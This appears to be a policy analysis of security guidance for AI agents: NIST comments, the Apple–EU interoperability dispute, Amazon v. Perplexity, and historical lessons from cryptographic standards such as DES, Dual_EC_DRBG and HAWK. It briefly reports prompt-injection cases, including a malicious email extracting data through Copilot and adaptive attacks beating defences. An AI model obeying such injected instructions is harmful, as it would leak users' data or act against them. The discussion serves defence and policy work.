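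The last advantage is clearer responsibility. When an agent causes a loss, the model's developer, the application's maker and the tool's owner can blame one another, and the user often did not see the steps that led to it. British regulators call this the "many hands problem" in a paper that Apple cites. If one company controls everything, the customer at least knows whom to pursue, though whether that company has to pay depends on its contracts and the law.

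None of these five advantages requires a secret interface, because an owner can review every connection even when the protocol is public, for example by keeping a list of approved MCP servers. The argument supports an owner's control over who takes part much better than it supports private specifications. Guidance that recommended both MCP and strict control over which servers an agent may use would give these companies most of the security they ask for.

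### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple published its 2024 paper after Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, made 15 requests for access to iPhone and iPad features. These features included messaging, the screen-sharing system and App Intents, the framework apps use to offer actions to Siri. Apple warned that if it had to grant every request, Meta could read a user's messages and emails, see every call, scan every photo and log every password.

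That is a worst case, which assumes that Apple would have to grant every request as Meta wrote it, without adding protections. The same paper describes a process in which Apple assesses each request, plans a solution and builds it only where that is feasible and appropriate under the act. Even so, App Intents deserves the attention Apple gave it, because an outside assistant with the full set of actions from every app would have much of the power that makes agents dangerous.

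In March 2025, the European Commission decided what Apple had to do for connected devices such as watches and headphones. According to *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025), Apple must give other companies' devices access as effective as its own products get, and may not require more cumbersome settings or additional steps from the user. The Commission maintains that the measures fully respect users' privacy and security and the integrity of Apple's systems.

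Apple appealed, objecting in particular to sharing notification content and the list of Wi-Fi networks a phone has joined. The phone encrypts this information and handles it locally. 9to5Mac's *Apple appeals EU law that requires it to share sensitive user data* quotes the objection that sharing it could give other companies personal data "that even Apple doesn't see". The blogger Tsai replied that nobody would share the data without the user's consent. In his view, Apple is locking customers in by not letting them choose to share their own information.

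For a simple accessory, Tsai's reply is the stronger argument. Someone who buys a Garmin watch to read notifications on it understands roughly what the watch will receive. The reply is weaker for agents, because the user can't foresee what an agent will do with broad access, and some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to it. An agent that reads a mailbox also reads what friends and colleagues wrote, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can send them convincing scams. Apple compared relying on consent here to letting each driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

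In its 2026 objection, Apple reviewed the powers that the Android draft would give to outside apps, including the power to draw over whatever app the user has open. Criminals have used this power on Android for years to place fake login boxes over real banking apps. Apple cites malware from 2022 that imitated more than 1,000 banking apps this way. iPhones don't let apps draw over one another. The overlay permission is probably Apple's best example because it is specific and the attack is known.

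Some of Apple's other evidence is less helpful to its case. Apple describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let a malicious email extract a user's data, and another in Google's Vertex AI, but each product has a single owner. It also cites a competition in which attackers succeeded against all 13 leading models with indirect prompt injection. That result supports putting limits outside the model, but it doesn't show that models on closed platforms are less vulnerable. Apple also overstates what the draft would do. It complains that the Commission reduced all protection to user consent, but later in the same document objects to the independent vetting that the draft allowed.

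The European Commission does not deny that opening a system can create risks. Its *Interoperability* page states that a gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Apple and the Commission disagree over who decides which measures meet that test. Apple wants to decide as the company that designed the system, while the Commission wants reasons it can check. The Commission's position is easier to defend where the system's owner sells a competing product. But a regulator needs considerable technical expertise to judge those reasons, and Apple complains that the Commission did not appear to have involved the EU's cybersecurity agency.

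The dispute has already affected a product. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that it would not release Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It had offered the Commission a version of its compromise, now named Trusted System Agent, and proposed to launch Siri AI at once while introducing the new system over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected all its proposals. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, responded that Apple had been "simply unable" to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

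In November Siri AI was still unavailable on European iPhones, although Mac owners in the EU had been able to use it since September. Apple therefore objects to the access it would have to give its rivals, not to running the assistant in Europe.

A European court rejected Apple's challenges to its duties under the act on 8 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026), though Apple could still appeal on points of law. In *European Court*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Budington (2026) welcomed the outcome, arguing that interoperability lets users decide which application serves them best. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the Commission finalised its Android measures that month and that Google has appealed.

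### Amazon v. Perplexity

Apple can keep an outside assistant off the iPhone by not building the interface the assistant needs. Amazon has less power over its customers' agents because it doesn't make their browsers, so it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, and it will log in to the customer's account and place the order.

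Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not authorise such agents. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself in the line of text that a browser sends to each website. Perplexity declined because this would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

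Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Its commercial complaints were that the Assistant degraded the shopping experience and that Amazon had to filter out AI visits before charging advertisers, as eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* describes. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. It also argued that the agent had done Amazon no real harm.

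Amazon's best security argument is that a store can treat agents differently if it can identify them, for instance by asking the customer to confirm an unusually large order. It can also notice when many agents start behaving strangely after reading the same page. However, identification also lets the store turn away every agent that skips its adverts or compares its prices with a rival's. Both companies had commercial motives, Perplexity to hide the Assistant and Amazon to expose it, so neither's account of the security risk is very reliable on its own.

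On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. She found strong evidence that it had entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. On that view, a website's owner can refuse access to an agent even if the customer has authorized it.

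Several public-interest groups supported Perplexity's appeal. EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI filed a joint brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

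On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on the Assistant's design. The software takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

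The judges also worried that if using an unapproved agent counted as hacking, as Amazon argued, customers themselves could face criminal charges, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes. They found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of lasting harm weak. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

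The ruling is a limited setback for the argument that a platform's owner should decide which agents may connect. The judges were assessing Amazon's evidence at an early stage of the case, so they did not find that shopping agents are safe. An agent that contacts a website from its maker's servers could still lead to liability. Amazon can also sue over its terms of service or try to block agents by technical means. The ruling also complicates the claim that control brings responsibility, because the court attributed the Assistant's access to the customer even though Perplexity runs the Assistant.

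Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, and Amazon returned to the district court with an amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim may avoid the difficulty Amazon met on appeal, because it would concern the actions of Perplexity's staff.

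The judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity has dismissed parts of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 1 December 2026).

### Restricting who may use powerful models

Some proposals would limit access to AI for security reasons without favouring closed platforms. The Foundation for American Innovation asked NIST to support "differential access" to advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Under its plan, the most powerful capabilities would go only to users who are traceable, have the right expertise and maintain internal controls. The foundation argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to secure a highly capable agent.

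AI companies already run programmes of this kind, but each sets its own criteria, often without explaining them, and does not recognise the others' approvals. The foundation wants CAISI to develop a common framework for credentials, so that a hospital's security team, for example, could prove its status once and use the result with several suppliers. This would restrict the models through a shared standard, which is nearly the opposite of asking each platform to set its own rules.

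Who may use a model and how that model connects to its tools are separate choices, and any combination is possible:

| | Anyone may use the model | Only vetted users may use the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Open protocol** | A public assistant that reaches its tools through MCP | A restricted cyber model that a hospital's security team connects to its own tools through MCP |
| **Closed platform** | A phone maker's assistant, available to every owner of the phone | A security company's own agent, sold only to approved customers |

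Differential access conflicts with open weights because developers cannot control who runs a model after publishing it. But it could reduce the need for open-weight models in emergencies like the Hugging Face intrusion, if portable credentials let closed suppliers recognise defenders and unlock tools for them in time. NIST could develop such credentials without taking a position on whether agents should connect through open protocols or closed platforms.

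## The case for voluntary guidance that favours no design

Most of the large organisations that answered NIST wanted it to favour neither open standards nor closed platforms. They asked it to add material on agents to documents that companies already use and to keep that material voluntary. NIST would state what a secure system must achieve, and companies would choose how to build it. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive filings and said the most common position was to extend the existing documents. Supporters include Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Trade associations for software, wireless and consumer electronics companies also wanted the guidance to stay voluntary.

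NIST could grant either of these requests without the other. For example, it could write a named protocol into an existing document, or publish a new framework that names none.

### Extending existing documents

Respondents mostly wanted NIST to build on four documents:

- The AI Risk Management Framework helps organisations manage the harm their AI systems could do to people, organisations and society.
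- SP 800-53 is a catalogue of specific security and privacy controls, such as logging and limits on access.
- The Cybersecurity Framework lists the results that a security programme should achieve, from preventing attacks to recovering from them.
- SP 800-218A describes secure practices for developing generative AI models.

NIST can adapt a framework by writing a profile, which picks out the outcomes that matter most for one technology or industry. For SP 800-53, it writes an overlay, which selects and adjusts controls. SP 800-53 already calls for organisations to give users, and programs acting for users, only the access their work requires. An overlay for agents could also require each agent to have its own account and lose its access when the task ends. A bank that already follows SP 800-53 could adopt the overlay without starting a second compliance programme.

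NIST had begun this work before it asked for comments. It published a draft of its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* in December 2025, and it plans one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents. But extending old documents can be slow. NIST released its concept paper for the overlays in August 2025, and fourteen months later the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

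The existing documents also rest on assumptions that don't fit agents. Anthropic gave NIST the example of a user who tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete emails. Yet all seven sample incidents in NIST's incident-response guide begin with "an attacker", and SP 800-218A excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. If NIST added agents to these documents without changing their scope, the guidance still wouldn't cover mistakes like this one.

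NIST dealt with part of this problem in the practices it published with the NSA and CISA in October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies built on the Cybersecurity Framework and the incident-response guide, but added a category for incidents in which the AI system is the source of harm. The category excludes actions an attacker causes through prompt injection.

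An executive at the security company Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The gap is smaller than it looks because a prompt injection has an attacker, so it fits the older guidance better. The executive's other complaint, that the list of things to monitor leaves out access tokens and agents' identities, matters more to companies that deploy agents. NIST's own workshop report, quoted by MeriTalk, concedes that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Extending the old documents can work, but NIST will have to rewrite some of their basic definitions.

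### Outcomes instead of designs

TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, made the fullest argument for outcome rules. These state a result, such as "an agent cannot use a tool without authorisation", whereas design rules state how to get that result, for example by naming a protocol. TechNet wanted NIST to set baseline outcomes for controlling access, recording what agents do, and undoing their mistakes. Requirements would rise with risk, so an agent that can change a company's live database would face stricter ones than an agent that drafts advertisements.

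TechNet uses aviation as its model, saying that regulators there replaced uniform restrictions with rules that depend on an operation's complexity and safety record. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, made the same comparison and cited the US aviation regulator's 2025 changes for light aircraft.

The analogy supports outcome rules for the design of a single aircraft or agent, but it is less helpful on enforcement and interfaces. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that fails to meet its rules, but NIST can't withdraw an agent. Aviation also has fixed interfaces. Aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their position in a set format so that other aircraft and controllers can read it.

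TechNet's main argument against design rules is that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. NIST's advice on passwords shows that this can happen. Its early guidance encouraged organisations to make people change their passwords regularly, which led many people to pick weak, predictable ones. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, but many organisations kept requiring them. The original advice was voluntary for private companies, so voluntary guidance can also freeze practice.

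It would be a similar mistake to require a person to approve every action an agent takes. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and users start to approve them without reading. NIST warned about this in August, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. A rule requiring approval for each step would have held these users to a method they had already moved away from.

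The banks' request was similar. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance. Their letter, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, asked for practical examples that each bank could adapt to its own risks "without prescribing a single implementation approach". Banks must satisfy their own regulators, so they want guidance that helps them show compliance without forcing them to replace working systems. ICBA, which represents community banks, asked more specifically for "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings and a way for a bank to tell which agent is acting and who approved its authority.

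Outcome rules work only if someone can measure the outcome. TechNet listed robustness against prompt injection as one possible target. But the Frontier Model Forum (2026), which welcomed voluntary guidelines and took no side between open and closed designs, called prompt injection an unsolved weakness and asked CAISI for repeatable ways to measure resistance to it. CCIA described the lack of standardised testing as a significant barrier to adopting agents. An agent could block 99% of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against someone who keeps rewording them. The Technology Policy Institute notes that filers cited adaptive attacks like these getting past defences more than 90% of the time.

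A design rule may be easier to check than an outcome for prompt injection. An auditor can confirm that a fixed control outside the model limits which accounts an agent can pay, even if nobody can say how often prompt injection will succeed. TechNet itself told CAISI that agents must combine fixed controls with defences that adapt to their behaviour, which is a design rule, though a broad one.

### Where these groups ask for interoperability

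Many groups that oppose prescribed designs still want agents from different companies to work together. TechNet asked NIST to prioritise interoperable ways of identifying agents. It objected to proprietary registries and "pay to play" schemes, which could shut out start-ups and open-source projects. It also asked CAISI to promote open protocols between agents, and cited Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, as a way for agents to delegate tasks "without relying on closed ecosystems".

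BSA, the software industry's association, suggested research into cryptographic records that show what an agent has permission to do. The two banking groups requested reference materials for secure dealings between different institutions' agents. CCIA warned that multi-agent systems can become unsafe if the agents have no shared way to verify one another.

These groups are therefore neutral about how a company builds its own agent, but much less so about how that agent connects to others. TechNet's letter is close to Anthropic's on connections. The main difference is that Anthropic made open protocols central to its argument about competition, whereas TechNet treated them as one of many ways to speed up adoption.

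### One requirement written three ways

Suppose NIST wants users to be able to revoke an agent's permission to make payments within a minute. Several respondents asked for revocation at machine speed, and Biometric Update reports that NIST's October principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST could write the requirement as an outcome, as an open protocol or as a platform feature:

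| Version | Possible wording | Who could comply | How an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | No payment that an agent requests more than 60 seconds after the user revokes its permission may go through. | Anyone whose system is fast enough | Revoke the permission, keep requesting payments and time the last one that succeeds |
| Open protocol | Agents must pay using OAuth 2.0 access tokens that expire within 45 seconds, and issuers must stop renewing tokens within 10 seconds of a revocation. | Anyone who implements OAuth, including the owner of a closed platform | Send a standard set of test messages and read the expiry time issued with each token |
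| Platform feature | The platform's operator must provide a switch that stops all of an agent's payments within 60 seconds. | Mainly companies that control both the agent and the payment service | Use the switch and inspect the operator's records |

The numbers in the protocol version follow from how access tokens work. A payment service often accepts a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer whether the user has revoked access. If the issuer takes up to *d* seconds to act on a revocation and each token lasts *L* seconds, the agent may be able to keep making payments for another *d* + *L* seconds. With the table's figures, that is 10 + 45 = 55 seconds. With one of the four-month tokens that the OpenID Foundation's members had seen, it could be four months, unless the service checks with the issuer before each payment.

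Companies could build the protocol version now. In its August post, NIST wrote that the ability to use tightly limited tokens "exists today", although the standards still need to evolve. But the protocol version would exclude some secure designs. A cryptocurrency wallet, for example, can record a revocation on the Ethereum blockchain, which adds a new block about every 12 seconds. Such a wallet would usually meet the one-minute limit without using OAuth, though network congestion could delay the revocation.

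The platform version would exclude more companies. A phone maker that runs both the assistant and the payment service could add the switch easily. An independent developer whose agent pays through customers' banks could offer it only if every bank cooperated.

The outcome version is the fairest to different designs, but an auditor needs more detail to apply it. The minute could start when the user presses the button or when the server receives the command, and these may be far apart if the phone has no signal. The rule also doesn't cover payments that the agent requested before the revocation but the bank hasn't yet sent. Auditors who made different assumptions could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

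A protocol test is cheaper and easier to repeat, but passing it doesn't guarantee the result. The issuer's tokens may expire on time while a faulty payment service keeps accepting them, so an auditor would still have to try a payment after the revocation.

NIST could state the outcome, define when the minute starts and publish the OAuth version as one way to comply. This would give the banks the practical examples they asked for, though buyers might treat the OAuth version as a requirement. It would also give outside auditors something specific to test. BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for industry, told NIST that voluntary frameworks combined with independent review can turn broad principles into working safeguards.

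### Agents from different companies

Specifying only an outcome is not enough when two companies' agents have to deal with each other. CCIA gave the example of a scheduling agent that books with a travel agency, using a token that confirms its identity and its permission to book. If NIST only told both companies to verify every agent they deal with, the scheduling agent's maker and the travel agency might issue signed tokens in different formats. Each company's own systems could check its tokens reliably, but neither company could read the other's.

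The companies need to agree on a token format, how to find the key that verifies a signature, and how to learn that a customer has revoked permission. Each pair of companies could settle these points separately, but 20 companies would then need up to 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2). The companies can still use different models and store their keys differently.

TechNet argued that outcome-based guidance itself supports interoperability, because companies with different technology would share a security baseline. But a shared baseline doesn't ensure interoperability, since the travel agency would know how reliable its checks must be but not what message to expect.

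Supporters of neutral guidance can reply that companies can agree on shared interfaces without government, as the quick spread of MCP suggests. Companies are also writing shared security guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March, 11 days after NIST's comment period closed. TechNet and CCIA had recommended the coalition's earlier security principles to NIST.

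This is a good reason for NIST not to write its own protocol, but it is weaker evidence that companies will settle on one way to verify each other's agents. MCP spread because every company that adopted it gained access to more tools. As the OpenID Foundation warned, companies have weak incentives to accept one another's credentials, and a company with a popular agent could run a registry that others have to pay for. TechNet's objections to such registries suggest that it doesn't expect the market to prevent them on its own.

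Competition law may also discourage companies from cooperating. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* that US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and it asks NIST to encourage a safe harbour for work on AI security. But a 2014 policy statement that treats sharing technical threat information as generally lawful remains in force, and the uncertainty did not stop competitors from adopting MCP. Antitrust risk is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the companies' commercial interests.

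TechNet wanted government to bring companies and standards bodies together, and to refer to consensus standards when agencies buy products. NIST could do this and still leave companies free to design their own agents. It could also recommend using a published protocol for dealings between companies without naming one. But the scheduling agent and the travel agency might then pick different protocols, so somebody would still have to narrow the choice.

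## Whether published designs are more secure

Supporters of open standards argue that outsiders who can read a design will find its flaws before criminals do. Owners of closed platforms can reply that criminals can read a published design too. Encryption has the longest record for testing both claims, because governments have issued standard ciphers since the 1970s, publishing some and keeping others secret. NIST ran several of these standardization efforts, including one that badly damaged its reputation.

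### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' 6 principles from 1883* (2004), is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience". The modern version, as Petitcolas defines it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

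If an enemy captures a cipher machine, the army can issue new keys the same night, but it may need years to design and distribute a new machine.

Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that an enemy knows how their system works, but it does not require them to publish the design. A government could build a cipher that would be secure under that assumption and still keep it secret as an extra precaution. The case for publishing also depends on the claim that designers cannot tell whether their work meets Kerckhoffs's test until outsiders have tried to break it.

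### DES and the Clipper chip

The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. IBM had designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for parts of it secret. Critics worried most about the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers that scramble the data, because the NSA might have hidden a weakness in them.

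The undisclosed choices in the design of DES had strengthened it. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way to work out a key by comparing how similar messages encrypt. DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained that the designers had known of the technique in 1974, chosen the cipher's tables to resist it and kept quiet at the NSA's request.

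DES failed because its keys were too short, a weakness everyone could see. A 56-bit key allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Publication had let outsiders measure the problem two decades earlier, but the government did not issue a successor until 2001.

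The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting police listen with legal authority. The NSA designed the chip's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and classified it. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data that police could use to recover the key. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if this block passed a 16-bit checksum, a short number used to check whether data is valid.

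Five outside cryptographers examined Skipjack in secret at the government's invitation and found no significant weakness. But the block of data meant to give police access was validated by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the device he tested. The user could then use the strong encryption without giving the police a usable block.

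Blaze didn't need to know how Skipjack worked. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds (repeated scrambling steps), but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The secret cipher was therefore sound, and the failure was in the system around it, which the outside panel had not reported on.

### AES

NIST chose the successor to DES through an open competition. It invited designs in 1997 and required entrants to publish them and to allow royalty-free use if they won. Fifteen entries qualified, and the teams had a strong incentive to break one another's ciphers. Cryptographers found a weakness in one entry, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published it in 2001 as the Advanced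 Encryption Standard (AES). Daemen and Rijmen had explained their reasons for each part of the cipher, including its tables, whereas people had been left to guess the reasons behind the tables in DES.

AES has held up well, even against AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had made the best attack on a weakened AES 200 to 800 times faster. The attack works on seven of the cipher's ten rounds and requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ (40 million trillion trillion) messages of the attacker's choice, so it threatens no real system.

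AES is the strongest single example in favor of publishing designs, but it also had longer keys than DES, several years of expert attention and a sponsor willing to wait. Posting a design online does not by itself provide any of these advantages.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST's next major case shows that publication can reveal a flaw without getting it fixed. In 2006 NIST recommended four random number generators, which encryption software uses to create keys. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can read what the keys protect. One of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. Its algorithm and its two constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve, were public, but the way the NSA had chosen the constants was not.

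The generator holds a secret number, *s*. At each step it multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the result. It also multiplies *P* by *s* and uses that result as its next secret number. Multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is infeasible, so an observer who sees *sQ* cannot find *s*.

However, whoever chose the constants could have picked a number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person could take the output *sQ* and calculate:

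*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

This reveals the generator's next secret number, which determines everything it produces from then on. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but an attacker can find them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possible back door at a conference in 2007, about a year after NIST published the generator. NIST kept recommending the generator for six more years. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) describes them as evidence that the NSA had subverted the generator. NIST then advised against using it, and in 2014 dropped it from its draft guidance.

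Outside experts who reviewed NIST's weak cryptographic standard blamed it on too little expertise at the agency and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told the agency to hire more specialists, use open competitions where appropriate and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice.

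One of the experts, the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest, thought the back door might have harmed few users but had considerably damaged NIST's credibility, Threatpost reported. The harm to users now looks more serious. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced the constant *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator, which would let whoever chose the new value decrypt customers' traffic.

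The NSA influenced two published algorithms, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, and nobody would explain the numbers in either. Those numbers strengthened DES but made a back door possible in Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders had no reliable way to tell which effect the numbers had, so publishing an algorithm without the reasons for its design only partly helps them judge whether it is secure.

NIST Internal Report 7977 (2016) sets out the agency's rules for developing cryptographic standards. NIST promised to analyse any constants in a design, ask for mathematical proofs of security, respond publicly to comments and acknowledge significant contributions from other agencies, including the NSA. It also conceded that following formal processes is "necessary but insufficient". The rules cover only cryptography, but the one on acknowledging contributions would also suit guidance on agents, since several companies have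 proposed their own products as the foundation for that guidance.

### The secret TETRA ciphers

Police forces, ambulance services and power companies in more than 100 countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from the 1990s. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published most of the standard but gave the encryption algorithms only to organisations that signed confidentiality agreements. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed that it had extracted the algorithms from a Motorola radio.

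One cipher, TEA1, accepts an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to find the right one within a minute. ETSI rejected the term "back door" and said export rules had determined the encryption's strength. Later that year it decided to publish the algorithms.

Secrecy stopped TEA1's users from learning that they had bought the weaker product, though it didn't cause the weakness. ETSI also kept TEA2 secret, reserving it for European public safety services, and the researchers found no comparable flaw in it. Secrecy kept independent researchers from examining TEA1 for more than two decades, until a small team with a radio uncovered the design. A foreign intelligence service could have done the same without telling anyone.

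### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a new standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. NIST wants signatures that will resist quantum computers, and in May 2026 it advanced HAWK and eight other designs to the third round of its review. A participant in the public forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's earlier warning that the main challenge for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions".

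During the public review, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had also proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could halve its security, measured in bits. They did not find a usable symmetry of this kind. Pulles was one of HAWK's own designers, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry behind Anthropic's other cryptographic result in July. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher supervising it was not a specialist in this kind of mathematics. The result cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program could recover a key in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

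The versions intended for real use remained impractical to attack. But to restore HAWK's security, the designers would have had to roughly double its parameters, and it would then have lost its advantage over rival designs. They withdrew it on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack.

Nobody had to replace any software, because nobody had deployed HAWK. If a government had adopted the design in secret, an outsider who obtained it could have found the same flaw after the signatures were in use. But experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, so publication gave researchers the chance to find it but didn't ensure that they would.

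### Anderson's model

These cases show that publication often helps defenders, but they don't show how much it helps attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

The model treats an attack as a test that finds a bug. Suppose testers would trigger a particular bug *r* times an hour on average. After *t* hours of testing, the chance that they still haven't found it is e⁻ʳᵗ, so the bug adds *r* × e⁻ʳᵗ to the expected failure rate. Testers will probably have found the common bugs by then, and the very rare ones seldom cause failures, so most of the remaining failures come from bugs that take about *t* hours to appear. Anderson added up the contributions of all the bugs in a large program and got a total failure rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K*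 depends on the quality of the original code.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug five times harder to find, and take *K* as 1 for simplicity. After 10,000 hours of testing, the open and closed versions of a program compare as follows:

| | Open program | Closed program |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Equivalent testing time with source code | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
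| Expected time for an attacker without special access to find a flaw | 10,000 hours | 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours |
| Expected time for an attacker who steals the source code | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Secrecy slows the attacker by a factor of five, but it has already slowed the testers by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. They don't cancel in the last row, where a company tests its program without using the source code and a thief then steals the code. That company is five times worse off than if it had published the code from the start.

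The result depends on strong assumptions, which Anderson lists in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The model assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and similarly distributed, testers find them at random, and developers fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson stresses that real systems often break these assumptions and the model is useful mainly for showing which departures matter.

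The most familiar departure is that companies are slow to fix flaws. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, according to a study that Anderson cites. His team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole period arguing over which department was to blame. In such cases, the company may not fix the flaw without the threat of publication.

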